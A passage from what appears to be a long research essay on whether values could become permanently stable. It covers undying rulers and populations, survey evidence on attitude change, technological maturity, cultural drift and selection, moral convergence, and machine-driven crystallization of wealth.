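A ruler might still pay for all this without caring about the distant future. *No Country for Old Men* models a dictator who has to spread a country's resources over an uncertain reign. In the model, the economy grows more slowly if the dictator expects a shorter reign, whether because of death or overthrow, and data from 116 countries support this prediction. The same logic plausibly applies to investments in surveillance or loyal machines, which are worth more to a ruler who expects to use them for longer.

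Ending ageing would strengthen this motive most for rulers who were already secure. Gaining 75 more years in power might lead a ruler to start planning for the next century, but gaining two more hardly would. A secure ruler could then keep increasing their security in stages, each time for selfish reasons, with any lasting stability as a by-product. Ending ageing would also remove one cause of change, but the ruler would still have to devote substantial resources to staying in power.

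The ruler's values might still drift over such a long life. MacAskill expects that people will eventually be able to alter their own minds so that certain beliefs or preferences never change. Doing this to preserve an ideology would be a deliberate effort, and it would not protect the ruler against coups.

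## A population that does not age

If only the ruler stopped ageing, younger people would still replace everyone else as they died, but if nobody aged, this cohort replacement would slow throughout society. The stability of values would then depend on how readily living adults change their minds and how many newcomers keep arriving.

### Changed minds and changed people

Average opinion can shift because people change their minds, or because people with different views replace them. Most long-running surveys question a new sample each time, so they can't follow individuals. The sociologist Glenn Firebaugh devised a way to estimate both parts anyway. The researcher fits the equation

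approval = a + b × (survey year) + c × (birth year).

Here b is how much approval rises each year among people born at the same time, and c is how much higher it is among people born one year later. Then

change within generations = b × (years between surveys)

change from replacement = c × (rise in the average birth year).

Suppose surveys in 2000 and 2020 give b = 0.6 percentage points and c = 0.4, and the average respondent's birth year moves from 1955 to 1970. Change within generations is 0.6 × 20 = 12 points, and replacement adds 0.4 × 15 = 6, for a total of 18. If nobody had died or come of age in those 20 years, the average birth year would have stayed at 1955 and approval would have risen by only 12 points.

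People born in the same year grow older between surveys, so b mixes the effect of changing times with the effect of ageing. If ageing makes people less approving, b is lower than it would be in a population that didn't age.

### Same-sex relationships, where most change came from living people

In *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021) applied Firebaugh's method to data from the General Social Survey. In that survey, the share of American adults who said sex between two adults of the same sex was "not wrong at all" rose from 11.8% in 1973 to 58.3% in 2018.

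| Period | Change within generations | Change from replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | −4.6 points | +4.8 points |
| 1991–2002 | +9.6 points | +4.9 points |
| 2002–2018 | +21.0 points | +8.2 points |
| 1973–2018 | +27.2 points | +17.4 points |

Over the whole period, change within generations accounts for about 58% of the rise and generational replacement for about 37%. The two don't add up to 100% because the equation assumes that opinion changes linearly.

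Taken literally, these figures imply that acceptance would have reached about 39% by 2018 if no one had joined or replaced the adults of 1973. That is still a large change, but well short of a majority. The true figure could be lower, because younger people may have helped to persuade older ones. The Society Pages' *Same Sex Different Attitudes* describes a 2013 Pew poll in which about a third of those who had changed their minds on same-sex marriage said it was because they knew someone gay. Some of those acquaintances were presumably younger.

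It could also be higher. When Kranjac and Wagmiller adjusted for changes in education, religious attendance, political views and several other characteristics, the estimated effect of replacement fell by 46%. Younger generations differed partly in characteristics that living adults can also change, for example by going back to college or leaving a church.

Before 1991, only the replacement of older generations by younger ones pushed acceptance up, while each generation became less accepting over time. A population without newcomers would probably have become less accepting in those years, unless ageing itself caused the decline within each generation.

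Rosenfeld, in *Moving a Mountain*, describes the speed of change on same-sex marriage as an exception to the general stability of American attitudes. By contrast, Downey, in *Sexual morality*, shows that nearly everyone thinks extramarital sex is wrong and that the percentage has hardly moved in more than 50 years, although most of today's adults weren't adults when the survey began. Replacement gives a society the opportunity to change its values, but newcomers may agree with the people they replace.

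### Do adults change their minds for good?

Firebaugh's method can't show whether a particular person has changed. For that, researchers have to ask the same people again. Kiley and Vaisey (2020) did this in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, using parts of the General Social Survey from 2006 to 2014 in which the same adults answered three times over four years. They tested 183 measures of attitudes and behaviour.

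They compared two accounts of what happens when someone gives a new answer. In the "active updating" account, the person has moved to a new position and will stay there until something else moves them. In the "settled dispositions" account, the person has a fixed tendency from early life, and the new answer is a temporary departure or a mistake. The accounts make different predictions about the third answer:

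third answer = α + β × [φ × (second answer) + (1 − φ) × (first answer)].

The number β measures how consistent people are, and φ measures how much more informative the recent answer is than the old one. φ is 0.5 if people have settled views, because both earlier answers are then equally informative, and it moves towards 1 if people update their views.

Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of updating for 75 of the 183 items, or about 40%. Most of the others showed only a little, with φ usually between 0.5 and 0.6. For example, when asked whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape, 257 of 2,259 people changed their answer between the first two interviews. If all these changes were temporary, about 129 people should have repeated their new answer in the third interview, and 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey treat the 18 extra people, less than 1% of the sample, as the evidence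 of lasting change. The number who changed their minds for good could be nearer 37, because some of them would be among the 129 expected by chance, but that is still under 2%.

The exceptions included all six questions about gay rights, which showed updating at a time when leading politicians were changing their positions. People also made lasting changes to their party affiliation, churchgoing, gun ownership and visits to bars. Other people or physical objects help keep such changes in place. For example, a new churchgoer makes friends at church, and a gun stays in the house. Confidence in the executive branch had the highest φ, but mainly because the president changed between interviews. Views on legalising marijuana, by contrast, showed little updating even though public opinion was moving quickly, so Kiley and Vaisey attribute that movement mostly to cohort replacement.

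Vaisey and Kiley later repeated the test with a different statistical method in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (2021). They treated each item in each group of respondents as a separate case, for a total of 536. A model of settled dispositions fitted better in 71% of cases and a model of active updating in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. Active updating fitted better in every group for only three items: reading a newspaper, owning a gun and going to a bar.

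This is good evidence that most adults don't durably change most of their views within four years, but much weaker evidence about centuries. If 1% of adults durably changed their view on some question every two years, and each adult was equally likely to do so, half would have changed within about 140 years. Kiley and Vaisey also acknowledge that the method can miss a shift that moves everybody equally in the same direction.

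Longer studies give more weight to adult experience. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) uses six long-running panels and argues that the results of shorter panels conflict with growing evidence that people's attitudes change after major life transitions. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* traces much of the disagreement to researchers asking whether people change instead of how much. The rate of change is what matters for an unageing population, because even very slow change adds up over time.

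### Does science advance one funeral at a time?

The physicist Max Planck wrote that new scientific truths gain acceptance because their opponents die and a younger generation grows up with those truths, not because the opponents change their minds. MacAskill suggests in an essay for Forethought that the same may be true of moral progress.

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested Planck's idea on 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, at an average age of 61, while still doing research. They took papers that each scientist had published as senior author in the five years before dying, and used an algorithm to find other papers on similar topics, which gave them 3,076 narrow subfields. They compared these with 31,142 subfields of eminent scientists who were still alive, matched on factors such as the scientist's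 age and where and when the original paper appeared. The two groups of subfields had followed similar paths until the deaths, so a later difference probably resulted from losing the scientist.

After a star died, the number of papers by former co-authors fell by about 21% compared with the matched subfields. Papers by scientists who had not co-authored with the star rose by about 9%, which made up for the loss within five years. These outsiders produced about 38% more papers that ended up among the most cited 1%, but no more of the least cited papers. Most of the growth came from scientists who had barely worked in the subfield before, many of whom weren't young.

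The stars' deaths therefore opened up these fields, but not quite in the way Planck described. Azoulay and colleagues note that earlier studies found little support for the idea that established scientists are slower than novices to accept revolutionary theories. Their own study is about ordinary research, and the newcomers' papers generally didn't overturn the field's existing beliefs. The stars also didn't seem to be using official power to keep others out. In their last five years, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that award US government health research grants, and three others edited journals. More likely, outsiders didn't want to compete with someone so dominant. Outsiders' papers rose by about 13% after the deaths of the more highly cited stars. After the deaths of the rest, they rose by 4%, which could be chance.

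In an earlier version of the paper, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that star scientists hold on to their positions "a bit too long". Scientists who didn't age could hold on for centuries. But the living stars slowed progress in their subfields without stopping it, and outsiders who stayed away were presumably publishing elsewhere, so science as a whole may have lost less than the subfields did. A star who retired or changed topics might also make as much room for outsiders as one who died.

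### Why adults become set in their ways

All this evidence comes from people who age, so it is risky to assume that people who don't age would behave the same way. What would happen depends on why adults change so little.

People may become less open to new ideas because their brains deteriorate with age. If so, a treatment that kept brains young would also keep people more open, and change within generations would speed up. The survey evidence gives this explanation limited support. Kiley and Vaisey found 22 items on which updating differed clearly by age, and younger adults updated more on most of them. But for several, including general political views and trust in other people, there was no sign of updating after age 30. Most people are still healthy at 30, so a treatment that kept everyone at that age might not make them any more open-minded.

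Early learning fits that pattern better. People may form lasting habits of thought while growing up, and then interpret new experiences in light of old ones. Ending ageing would not change this, so each generation would carry the values of its youth into later centuries. But some views form later. On eight items, including whether ageing parents should live with their children, people over 30 updated more than younger people did. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that people may not think much about such questions until they have to. A person who lived for a thousand years might have many careers and marriages, and so many more occasions to reconsider, though frail parents would no longer be one of them.

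Social position could also keep views from changing. Adults have jobs, friends and reputations that depend on their views, and senior people can discourage challengers just by being there. If social position matters in this way, how rigid an unageing society became would depend on how often people changed roles. Term limits, compulsory career breaks or boredom could create that turnover even if nobody died.

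All three probably contribute, and nobody has been able to separate them in people who don't age. Many views settle early in life, so ageing is unlikely to account for most of the rigidity.

### How many newcomers would there be?

Even a society without ageing would have some newcomers. People would still die in accidents, and others would want children. Suppose every current adult opposes some reform, every newcomer supports it, and any adult who durably changes their mind starts to support it. If a share r of the population is replaced at random each year and a share c of the remaining opponents change their minds, the share still opposed after t years is

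exp(−(r + c) × t).

The table shows how long it takes for support to reach half. Replacing 1 person in 80 each year is roughly the pace in a society where people live for 80 years. One in 2,000 is a possible pace if people die only from accidents and infections, and births equal deaths.

| Opponents who change their minds each year | 1 in 80 replaced each year | 1 in 2,000 replaced each year | Nobody replaced |
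|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 years | 1,400 years | Never |
| 0.1% | 51 years | 460 years | 690 years |
| 0.5% | 40 years | 130 years | 140 years |

If adults never change their minds, ending ageing delays the reform by more than 1,300 years. If 0.5% of opponents change their minds each year, the delay is about 90 years. Changes of mind make little difference while people die at today's rate, but they become the main way for society to change once people stop dying of old age. The example counts only opponents who become supporters. Real people also change their minds in the other direction, which would make the delay longer.

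Births can also continue without deaths. If a population grew by 1% a year and nobody died, newcomers would be half of it after about 70 years, which isn't much slower than replacement today. But after a thousand years the population would be about 21,000 times larger, so this growth couldn't last long on Earth. New digital minds would need much less room. MacAskill expects the vast majority of new beings to be AI, and they could quickly outnumber the original humans. Being a majority wouldn't give newcomers influence, though, if the incumbents kept the votes, the money and the senior jobs.

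Replacement might eventually regain its old speed. When newcomers replace people at random, the average birth year advances each year by the replacement rate times the average age. If 1 in 2,000 people were replaced each year and the average age were 40, it would advance by 0.02 years per year. But the average age would keep rising, and once it approached 2,000, the average birth year would again advance by about one year per year. Firebaugh's formula implies that opinion would then change as fast as it does now, though it would lag far behind the views of the young. This assumes that new generations would keep differing from earlier ones as much as they do today, which they might not if nearly all their teachers and employers were centuries old.

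### Would longer lives stop moral progress?

Some philosophers object to life extension on these grounds. *The ethics of human life extension* argues that radically longer lives could make humanity less able to evolve, culturally as well as biologically, and so more vulnerable to extinction. The Conversation's *The rich are pouring millions into life extension research* argues that people would have to have fewer children to avoid overpopulation, and that the slower turnover of generations could hinder moral progress.

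Others base the objection on what the old owe the young. First Things' *Obsession With Radically Extending Longevity Could Hurt Society* quotes the bioethicist Leon Kass's view that older people must "wither and give ground" if the young are to flourish. Reason's *Is the Quest to 'Solve Death' Selfishly Immoral?* criticises the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, who thinks a world with few new people would become a "long, boring rerun".

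Reason replies that the aim of the research is to keep people young for longer, not to prolong old age. This counters the worry that society would fill up with frail pensioners, but it counters the worry about values only if aging is what makes people rigid. Fight Aging!'s *Opposing the Argument that Increased Longevity Will Slow Progress* (2013) points out that leaders, fashions and opinions already come and go well within a lifetime. The figures on same-sex relationships support that, but the marijuana results suggest that some rapid changes in opinion depend on new people.

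The blogger nostalgebraist makes a different complaint, that people who want to abolish death want to "freeze time in place" and keep control of a future that should belong to their descendants. *Being against involuntary death and being open to change are compatible* rightly replies that someone can want to live without wanting to control the future. But values might stagnate even if nobody wanted them to, because people who are sincerely open to change may still rarely change. *Effects of anti-aging research on the long-term future* lists similar stagnation in institutions as a likely effect, giving the example of the same people running the top 50 technology companies for decades.

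The objection also holds only if newcomers' values are better on average than those of the people they replace, not just different. A society that had abolished slavery would have good reason to welcome slower change in its views on slavery. And if faster moral progress were worth so many deaths, it is hard to see why today's lifespan would be the right one rather than a shorter one. These replies make stagnation a poor reason to let people die, but they don't make stagnation less likely.

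### Choosing the values of the next generation

Newcomers bring change only if they differ from the people already there. Parents today influence their children's values imperfectly. MacAskill thinks people will be able to choose the preferences of the AI systems they create and, with advanced enough technology, those of their biological children. Dictators could then stay in power with little surveillance or force by having citizens designed to support them.

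A population that does not age could entrench its values even without a dictator. MacAskill worries that moral progress may require new minds to form their views without too much pressure from their elders. If each generation designs the next to share its moral norms, the norms held when the technology first becomes available could last.

Permanent values would often be a by-product of choices made for other reasons. Parents might choose honesty or kindness because they want a pleasant child, and companies would give AI systems values that customers like. A ruler who has citizens designed to be loyal may only want to stay in power. But a religious community would be deliberately aiming for permanence if it designed its children to be believers so that the religion would never die out. The technology might be identical in each case, and aiming for permanence could take almost no extra work.

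Accurate copying keeps values stable only as long as parents want to pass on their own values. Parents who can choose their children's values could pick different ones, perhaps because they wish they were braver or less prejudiced. Fashions could then change a generation's values faster than upbringing ever did.

### Editing one's own values

People might also use such technology on themselves. MacAskill gives the example of a religious zealot who chooses to become so certain of their faith that no evidence could change their mind. If the zealot does this to keep the faith forever, it is dedicated effort, though only by one person.

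Values could also become permanent as a by-product of other motives. In Forethought's essay, a political extremist adopts an irrevocable preference for their party to prove their loyalty, and ordinary people come under social pressure to make themselves permanently incapable of accepting views that their community finds repugnant. Someone who gives in to that pressure wants to be trusted or left alone, and may not care what anyone believes in a thousand years. If enough people gave in, a passing moral fashion could become permanent.

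Some edits would also leave people with no wish to reverse them, even if they could. MacAskill's example is a person who chooses to want to obey a religious teacher and also to want to keep that desire. But the same technology could make people more open-minded, for example by restoring the flexibility they had at 18, and a society that worried about stagnation might encourage this.

Ending ageing would make both kinds of control more powerful. With a 1 in 2,000 chance of accidental death each year, people would live 2,000 years on average, so a million years would span about 500 lifetimes. If people's values never changed during their lives, each generation would have to pass on about 99.98% of its values for 90% to survive the million years. With a new generation every 30 years, each would have to pass on 99.9997%. Without either kind of control, though, ending ageing would not come close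 to making values permanent. Even among people who escaped accidents, 90% would keep a value for a million years only if each person's yearly chance of abandoning it were no higher than about one in ten million, which is far too low for the surveys of living adults to detect.

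## A civilisation with nothing left to invent

Even people who never aged might change their values if a new invention changed how they lived. Finnveden and colleagues therefore put technological maturity first among their four conditions for default stability. They argue that new technologies change which values help a group succeed and which ideas spread easily. Once every major technology exists, one large source of change disappears.

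The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined technological maturity in 2013 as having capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible level. A society that stagnated because it ran out of money or banned research could start inventing again, which would put its values under pressure again. A mature society would have nothing important left to invent unless it first lost some of its technology, for example in a war. People pay for research to become richer, healthier or better armed, so a society could reach maturity without anyone wanting permanence, and any stability that followed would be a by-product.

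### From farming to hierarchy

Farming is the clearest example of a technology that changed values. It allowed large groups to live close together, and such groups did better with more hierarchical government. Finnveden and colleagues think this probably shifted people's values from favouring equality to accepting hierarchy. The historian Ian Morris argues more broadly in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015) that the way a society gets its energy largely determines which values work for it. On this view, foragers tend to be egalitarian, farmers accept kings and lords, and industrial societies turn against political inequality again.

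Farming could spread without anyone being persuaded to adopt it. Assadi explains that it produced more food from the same land, so farmers became more numerous and tended to win when they fought foragers over territory. The foragers moved away, died or took up farming. After thousands of years, nearly everyone was a farmer, even though early farmers were worse fed and more diseased than foragers. The geographer Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it for humanity.

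In this example, values and practices changed together, since people who insisted on equality couldn't easily get the benefits of hierarchy. AGI might separate the two. Finnveden and colleagues expect values to constrain AGI's behaviour much less than people's, if someone has solved alignment. An AGI that ultimately wanted equality could run a strict hierarchy for as long as that was useful. New technologies would then stop favouring particular values even before technological maturity. New technologies would also matter less if one coalition already dominated the world, because hardly any invention would give a powerless group enough advantage to overthrow it. The end of invention therefore makes the most difference where many groups still compete and people's values limit what they are willing to do.

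### Printing and the Reformation

Printing affected values by changing how ideas spread. Johannes Gutenberg built the first European press with movable type in about 1450. By 1500, 60 of Europe's 100 largest cities had a press. The price of books eventually fell by around 85%, partly because paper and ink became cheaper. Martin Luther's 30 publications sold over 300,000 copies between 1517 and 1520.

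The economist Jared Rubin tested whether printing presses helped to make cities Protestant. Rich, literate and independent cities may have been more open to both presses and Protestantism, so Rubin (2012), a working version of *Printing and Protestants*, used each city's distance from Mainz to isolate the effect of the press. Printing spread outwards from Mainz in rough circles, but distance from Mainz shouldn't have affected a city's religion except through printing. By this method, having a press by 1500 made a city 52 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1530, 44 points by 1560 and 29 points by 1600. The abstract of the published paper, Rubin (2014), gives only the 1600 effect, as at least 29 points.

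Distance from Mainz may partly reflect influences other than printing. Luther's town of Wittenberg is only 250 miles from Mainz, and Rubin found that Protestantism also spread geographically for reasons unrelated to printing. Neighbouring cities also resemble each other in many ways, which also made the statistical evidence on the plough so uncertain. Printing probably had a real effect, but it could easily be smaller than 52 points.

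For the argument from maturity, the timing of the effect matters more than its exact size. Luther published his theses 67 years after Gutenberg's invention, and Europe spent more than a century fighting over the results. The last important invention might also take generations to affect people's values, so we shouldn't expect those values to settle as soon as invention stops. The effect of early presses also faded during the sixteenth century. Rubin suggests that by then politics and the wider spread of printing mattered more to whether Protestantism lasted.

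Printing wasn't the only cause, either. It could spread new doctrines, but someone had to think of them first. Many people already resented the papacy, and the Ottoman threat made the Pope and the Emperor more willing to make concessions to the reformers.

### Do values stand still when technology does?

If invention were the main reason values change, they should have been very stable when technology changed slowly. Nobody surveyed people's values then, so the only evidence is historical, and it is mixed.

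Ancient Egyptians worshipped many of the same gods for about 3,000 years. In the fourteenth century BC the pharaoh Akhenaten tried to replace them with a single god, but later pharaohs restored the old religion. Christianity eventually ended that religion without any new technology comparable to printing. The Roman Empire converted quickly. Hanson says in *Our Big Oops* (2025) that Christians took over the empire by doubling about every 20 years for three centuries. Those 15 doublings would turn 1,000 believers into 33 million.

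Conquest and political pressure can change values too. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse mention the long history of religious conversion by conquest, the countries that abolished slavery under pressure from Britain, and the spread of democratic values in Germany and Japan after the Second World War. They also describe how the Mormon Church gave up polygamy, which had been one of its defining practices. In 1890, after intense pressure from the US government, the Church's president had a revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Technology helped decide who had power in some of these cases, but none of them needed a new invention at the time.

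So values can change a great deal while technology hardly changes. Slow technological change may still have made values change more slowly. Hanson describes the peasant cultures of 300 years ago as reluctant to change, at a time when the world's population doubled only about once every thousand years. But he doesn't think that reluctance alone kept those cultures from changing.

### Hanson's account of cultural drift

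People copy each other's behaviour, and groups with more useful behaviour tend to grow or attract imitators. According to Hanson, this keeps a culture suited to its circumstances only if there are enough different cultures, and strong enough selection between them, to cope with how fast circumstances and the cultures themselves change. Hanson compares this to driving, where a car stays on the road only if the driver can see and steer well enough for its speed.

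Three hundred years ago, there were hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures, and war, famine and disease often destroyed them. When one adopted harmful norms, its neighbours soon replaced it. Peasant life may therefore seem stable partly because the cultures that adopted harmful norms did not survive.

Since then, Hanson argues, these cultures have merged into a few hundred national ones and then into a single culture shared by the world's elites. Peace and wealth mean that cultures rarely die, while the world economy doubles in under 20 years and people admire activists who push for large cultural changes. Businesses still try out many products and methods, so selection works well on those. It works badly on norms that individuals can't easily change alone, such as norms about family size. Hanson calls the result cultural drift, meaning change that selection doesn't correct.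 (It may or may not be value drift in the sense of a change that people's earlier values would have rejected.)

A small model shows what selection contributes. Suppose a norm moves by a random step of typical size 1 each generation, and selection then removes a share s of its distance from the most useful position. In the long run, its typical distance from that position is

1 ÷ √(s(2 − s)).

If s is 10%, this is about 2.3 steps, however long one waits. If s is zero, there is no limit to how far the norm can drift, and it moves about 32 steps from its starting point in a thousand generations and about 180 in a million years. Technological maturity would stop the most useful position from moving, but not the random steps.

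But some of the change Hanson describes isn't random. In Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars*, which paraphrases several of Hanson's conversations, Hanson says that people have partly gone back to the values of foragers because wealth has removed the pressures that made them live like farmers. They still obey bosses at work, but outside it they want travel, art, democracy and more sexual freedom. This kind of change would presumably end once people had gone all the way back, or once they stopped getting richer. Only the random part of Hanson's account conflicts with the idea that maturity would stabilise values.

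Hanson expects the random part to do enough damage to shrink the world's population and economy and stop innovation. Small religious groups with many children, such as the Amish, would then take over within a few centuries, build a new rich and peaceful world culture, and drift again. In an October 2026 post on his blog, *Overcoming Bias*, Hanson still warns that civilisations may keep rising and falling indefinitely. Innovation could then stop many times without values ever becoming stable.

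*Considerations on Cultural Drift*, a blog essay based on an interview with Hanson, accepts much of his diagnosis but considers the predicted collapse of innovation its weakest part. Hanson relies on economic models in which a shrinking population produces fewer ideas, but Charles Jones, who wrote the main paper, says its results aren't a forecast. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, leading researchers on cultural evolution, think that universities and other specialised institutions have made innovation less dependent on population size. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics. Hanson accepts that cheap human-level AI would keep innovation going, but he doubted it would arrive in time. That doubt now looks like a poor reason to expect collapse.

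According to the essay, Hanson's argument is also somewhat circular. Hanson warns that a badly adapted culture will die out and lose what it treasures, but also says that the wish to protect those things from selection is part of what makes the culture badly adapted.

These objections mostly concern whether drift would ruin civilisation. Harmless drift would undermine stability just as much, and the objections give little reason to think that it would stop.

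### What chance alone would do

Biologists have a standard model of drift without any selection, and it can also describe norms. Suppose there are N people in each generation, and each of them copies the norm of somebody chosen at random from the generation before. Measure diversity by the chance that two people hold different norms. Two people copy the same person with probability 1/N, and then they must agree, so after t generations

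diversity = starting diversity × (1 − 1/N)^t.

In a population of 10,000, diversity halves in about 6,900 generations, or around 200,000 years if a generation is 30 years. Eventually everyone holds the same norm. Chance determines which one, and a norm that 30% of people hold at the start has a 30% chance of becoming universal. The resulting stability is entirely unplanned, since nobody prefers that norm and it has no advantage over the others.

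How long diversity takes to halve depends on how many people are copied. If all eight billion people were equally likely to be copied, it would take over 150 billion years. But if everyone in each generation copied one of the same 100 people, it would take 69 generations, or about 2,000 years.

The model also assumes that nobody ever has a new idea. Suppose instead that each person has a small chance u of inventing a new norm instead of copying an old one. Diversity then settles at about

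2Nu ÷ (1 + 2Nu).

| Chance of a new norm each time someone copies | Long-run diversity among 10,000 people |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0% |
| 1 in 1 million | 2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 67% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% |

If each person in a population of 10,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of introducing a new norm, about one new norm appears per generation, yet two people chosen at random will usually disagree. The mix of norms also keeps changing, as old ones disappear by chance and new ones spread.

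People tend to copy the majority or those with high status rather than copy at random, and a strong preference for the majority view would eliminate most new norms while they were still rare. A conformist society could therefore stay uniform even with a steady supply of new ideas.

The model still exposes a gap in the argument from maturity, because new ideas could keep appearing after new technologies stopped. People who had every possible machine could still found religions, write novels and think of new objections to their parents' morals. Finnveden and colleagues partly avoid this problem by counting new ways of organising society as "technology". If the word covered every idea that might change people's values, a mature society's values would be stable almost by definition. But that kind of maturity would be much harder to reach than Bostrom's, and it is unclear how anyone would know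 they had reached it.

### Stagnation gives selection time

The end of technological change might even cause values to change, by giving the most competitive practices time to spread everywhere. Assadi calls this a selective sweep, the biologists' term for an advantageous trait spreading through a whole population. At present, technology changes too quickly for this to happen. Assadi cites the saying that generals always fight the last war, which is a mistake only if the next war will be different.

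How long a sweep takes depends on the advantage. Suppose that in each generation a norm's numbers grow by a share a more than those of its rivals. It then goes from 1% of the population to 99% in

9.2 ÷ ln(1 + a)

generations. The table uses generations of 30 years.

| Advantage per generation | Time to spread from 1% to 99% |
|---|---|
| 100% | 400 years |
| 10% | 2,900 years |
| 1% | 28,000 years |
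| 0.1% | 280,000 years |

Industrial technology has existed for about 250 years, so only norms with enormous advantages could have swept the world in that time. If technology stopped changing for a million years, even an advantage of 0.1% would be decisive. It would also easily outweigh chance, which matters only when the advantage is below about one divided by the population size, or 0.01% in a population of 10,000.

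This is why Assadi thinks modern life may make us underestimate competition. Many common practices seem to be competitive disadvantages. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and more energy would help their economies. Countries can afford such choices partly because they are far richer than they need to be to survive. But fixed resources can presumably provide only so much wealth, and once growth reached that limit, a rising population could bring incomes back down to subsistence. People struggling to survive would have less to spare for anything that didn't help them compete.

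If Assadi is right, values could become stable by default after technological maturity, but they would not be the values people held when they reached it. Selection would first replace those values with whichever ones spread best, which could take hundreds of thousands of years. Assadi allows for three exceptions: a world government, strong coordination between powers, and a strong advantage for defenders.

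The argument depends on values affecting who succeeds, and Finnveden and colleagues' fourth condition rules that out. That condition may be hard to meet in full. Two AI systems might be equally good at gaining resources, but one may want to spend them and the other to keep investing them. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that people who care about the distant future are likely to save more, so their share of the world's wealth could grow even if they never persuaded or coerced anyone. If one group's wealth grew by 0.1 percentage points a year more than another's, the ratio of its wealth to the other's would increase about 20,000-fold over 10,000 years.

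Selection doesn't always settle on one set of practices, either. Suppose most people are trusting, which makes cheating profitable. As cheats multiply, strict enforcement becomes worth its cost. Once enforcement has driven the cheats out, people save money by going back to trust, and the cycle could repeat indefinitely without any new technology. Assadi claims only that one set of practices may remain dominant, which seems right.

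### Would everyone reach the same conclusions?

Values could also settle because people had all thought about them long enough to reach the same conclusions. When MacAskill and Moorhouse showed people drafts of their essay, a surprising number believed that under the right conditions even a global dictator would work out what is truly valuable and mostly achieve it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether most people with power would come to see accurately what is good and be motivated to act on it. Stability requires less than this, because people could agree on a mistaken view for just as long as on an accurate one. But many of their doubts are about whether people would agree at all, and those doubts apply to stability too.

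People already agree on a lot, such as the value of health, wealth and freedom, which is one reason to expect agreement in future. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that these things are useful for almost any goal. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter will both want to cure diseases. With very advanced technology, though, the first might create beings in undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences, which the second would consider nearly worthless. People also have strong reasons to conform at present, as the Mormons did, and they haven't reflected on morality very much. Views that are close now could end up far apart, just as two people who set off in directions one degree apart are 17 centimetres apart after ten metres but almost two miles apart after a hundred miles.

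Past moral change is also weak evidence. The World Values Survey shows values becoming more secular and more concerned with self-expression as countries industrialise and then move into knowledge-based work. People might be getting wiser, but MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the trend may be a single wave of liberal values, and that a different wave could easily have occurred instead, or that globalisation rewards countries for conforming. Liberal societies may also do better economically at the present level of technology. In that case, the trend might not survive AGI, which would take away the economic value of human labour. Values could then settle at maturity, but possibly far from liberalism.

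Superintelligent advisers would help people correct factual mistakes and bad reasoning, which may cause much of today's disagreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine each person running billions of simulations of how they would think after millions of years of reflection. They doubt that many people would follow the results. Politicians, for example, choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out, rather than whether it is wrong. Someone buying their partner a birthday present may suspect that, after endless ethical reflection, they would conclude that they should spend the money on strangers, but still buy the present. Even a good argument may not persuade someone whose existing views are too far from its conclusion. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC.

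If there are no moral facts independent of what people think, MacAskill and Moorhouse are most doubtful that reflection would lead people to the same values. Reflection would then start from each person's own preferences and leave too many questions open. Two people might both become classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and still disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. People also have to decide how to reflect, including how much to trust their first intuitions and how far to let an argument take them from their starting views. MacAskill and Moorhouse see no reason why different people would make all these choices the same way.

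### The moral realist's reply

Moral realists, who think there are moral facts whatever anyone believes, can reply that the comparison with walkers assumes the walkers have no destination. If there is a moral truth to find, good reasoning moves people towards it. The earlier formula for a norm under selection then also applies to beliefs, with s as the share of a person's remaining error that each round of reflection removes. Differences between people stay within limits for any s above zero, however small, but keep growing if s is zero.

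The philosopher Derek Parfit defended a version of this view in *On What Matters* (2011). He argued that people would have similar moral beliefs if they knew all the relevant facts, thought carefully about the arguments, and were free from distorting influences such as self-interest. On this view, today's disagreements are only weak evidence against such agreement, because nobody has met those conditions. A realist can also say that questions about which experiences are best have correct answers, even if the questions are too hard for us to answer.

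MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that convergence is more likely if moral realism is true, but they expect a problem with motivation. The moral truth might seem very strange to most people and demand things they don't want to do. Philosophers disagree about whether believing that something is wrong always gives a person some motivation to avoid it. If it does, people might avoid learning the truth, as they might avoid a lecture on how much they should give to charity. If it doesn't, everyone could agree on what is right without changing how they act. Hanson, in Lantz's paraphrase, also doubts the power of argument, saying that arguments rarely change values much because people mostly go along with changes in the world around them.

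The realist's reply therefore makes shared beliefs more plausible than shared behaviour. Realism could also be true even if people could not discover the facts. Then s would be zero, and reflection would work as if there were no facts.

Failure to agree wouldn't necessarily prevent stability, though. If everybody reflected until no argument could move them, their values would be fixed even if no two people agreed. MacAskill and Moorhouse are asking whether the future will be good, and permanent disagreement may be a disaster in that sense, but stability depends on whether people run out of new arguments. AI could bring that point closer by doing millions of years of thinking in a short time, just as it could speed up the discovery of the last technologies. People who refused to listen would keep their old values in the meantime, but an argument could still change them.

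## Machine owners whose property keeps their values

The world's balance of values could stay the same without any agreement between groups, if each group kept the same share of the world's wealth. Christiano (2014), in *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*, argues that machines might bring this about. Who was rich a thousand years ago seems to have had little predictable effect on the world today, but whoever is rich soon after human-level AI arrives might stay influential for a very long time, even if nobody intends it. Christiano calls this a "crystallization of influence" and finds it plausible but far from certain.

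### A world where everyone keeps their share

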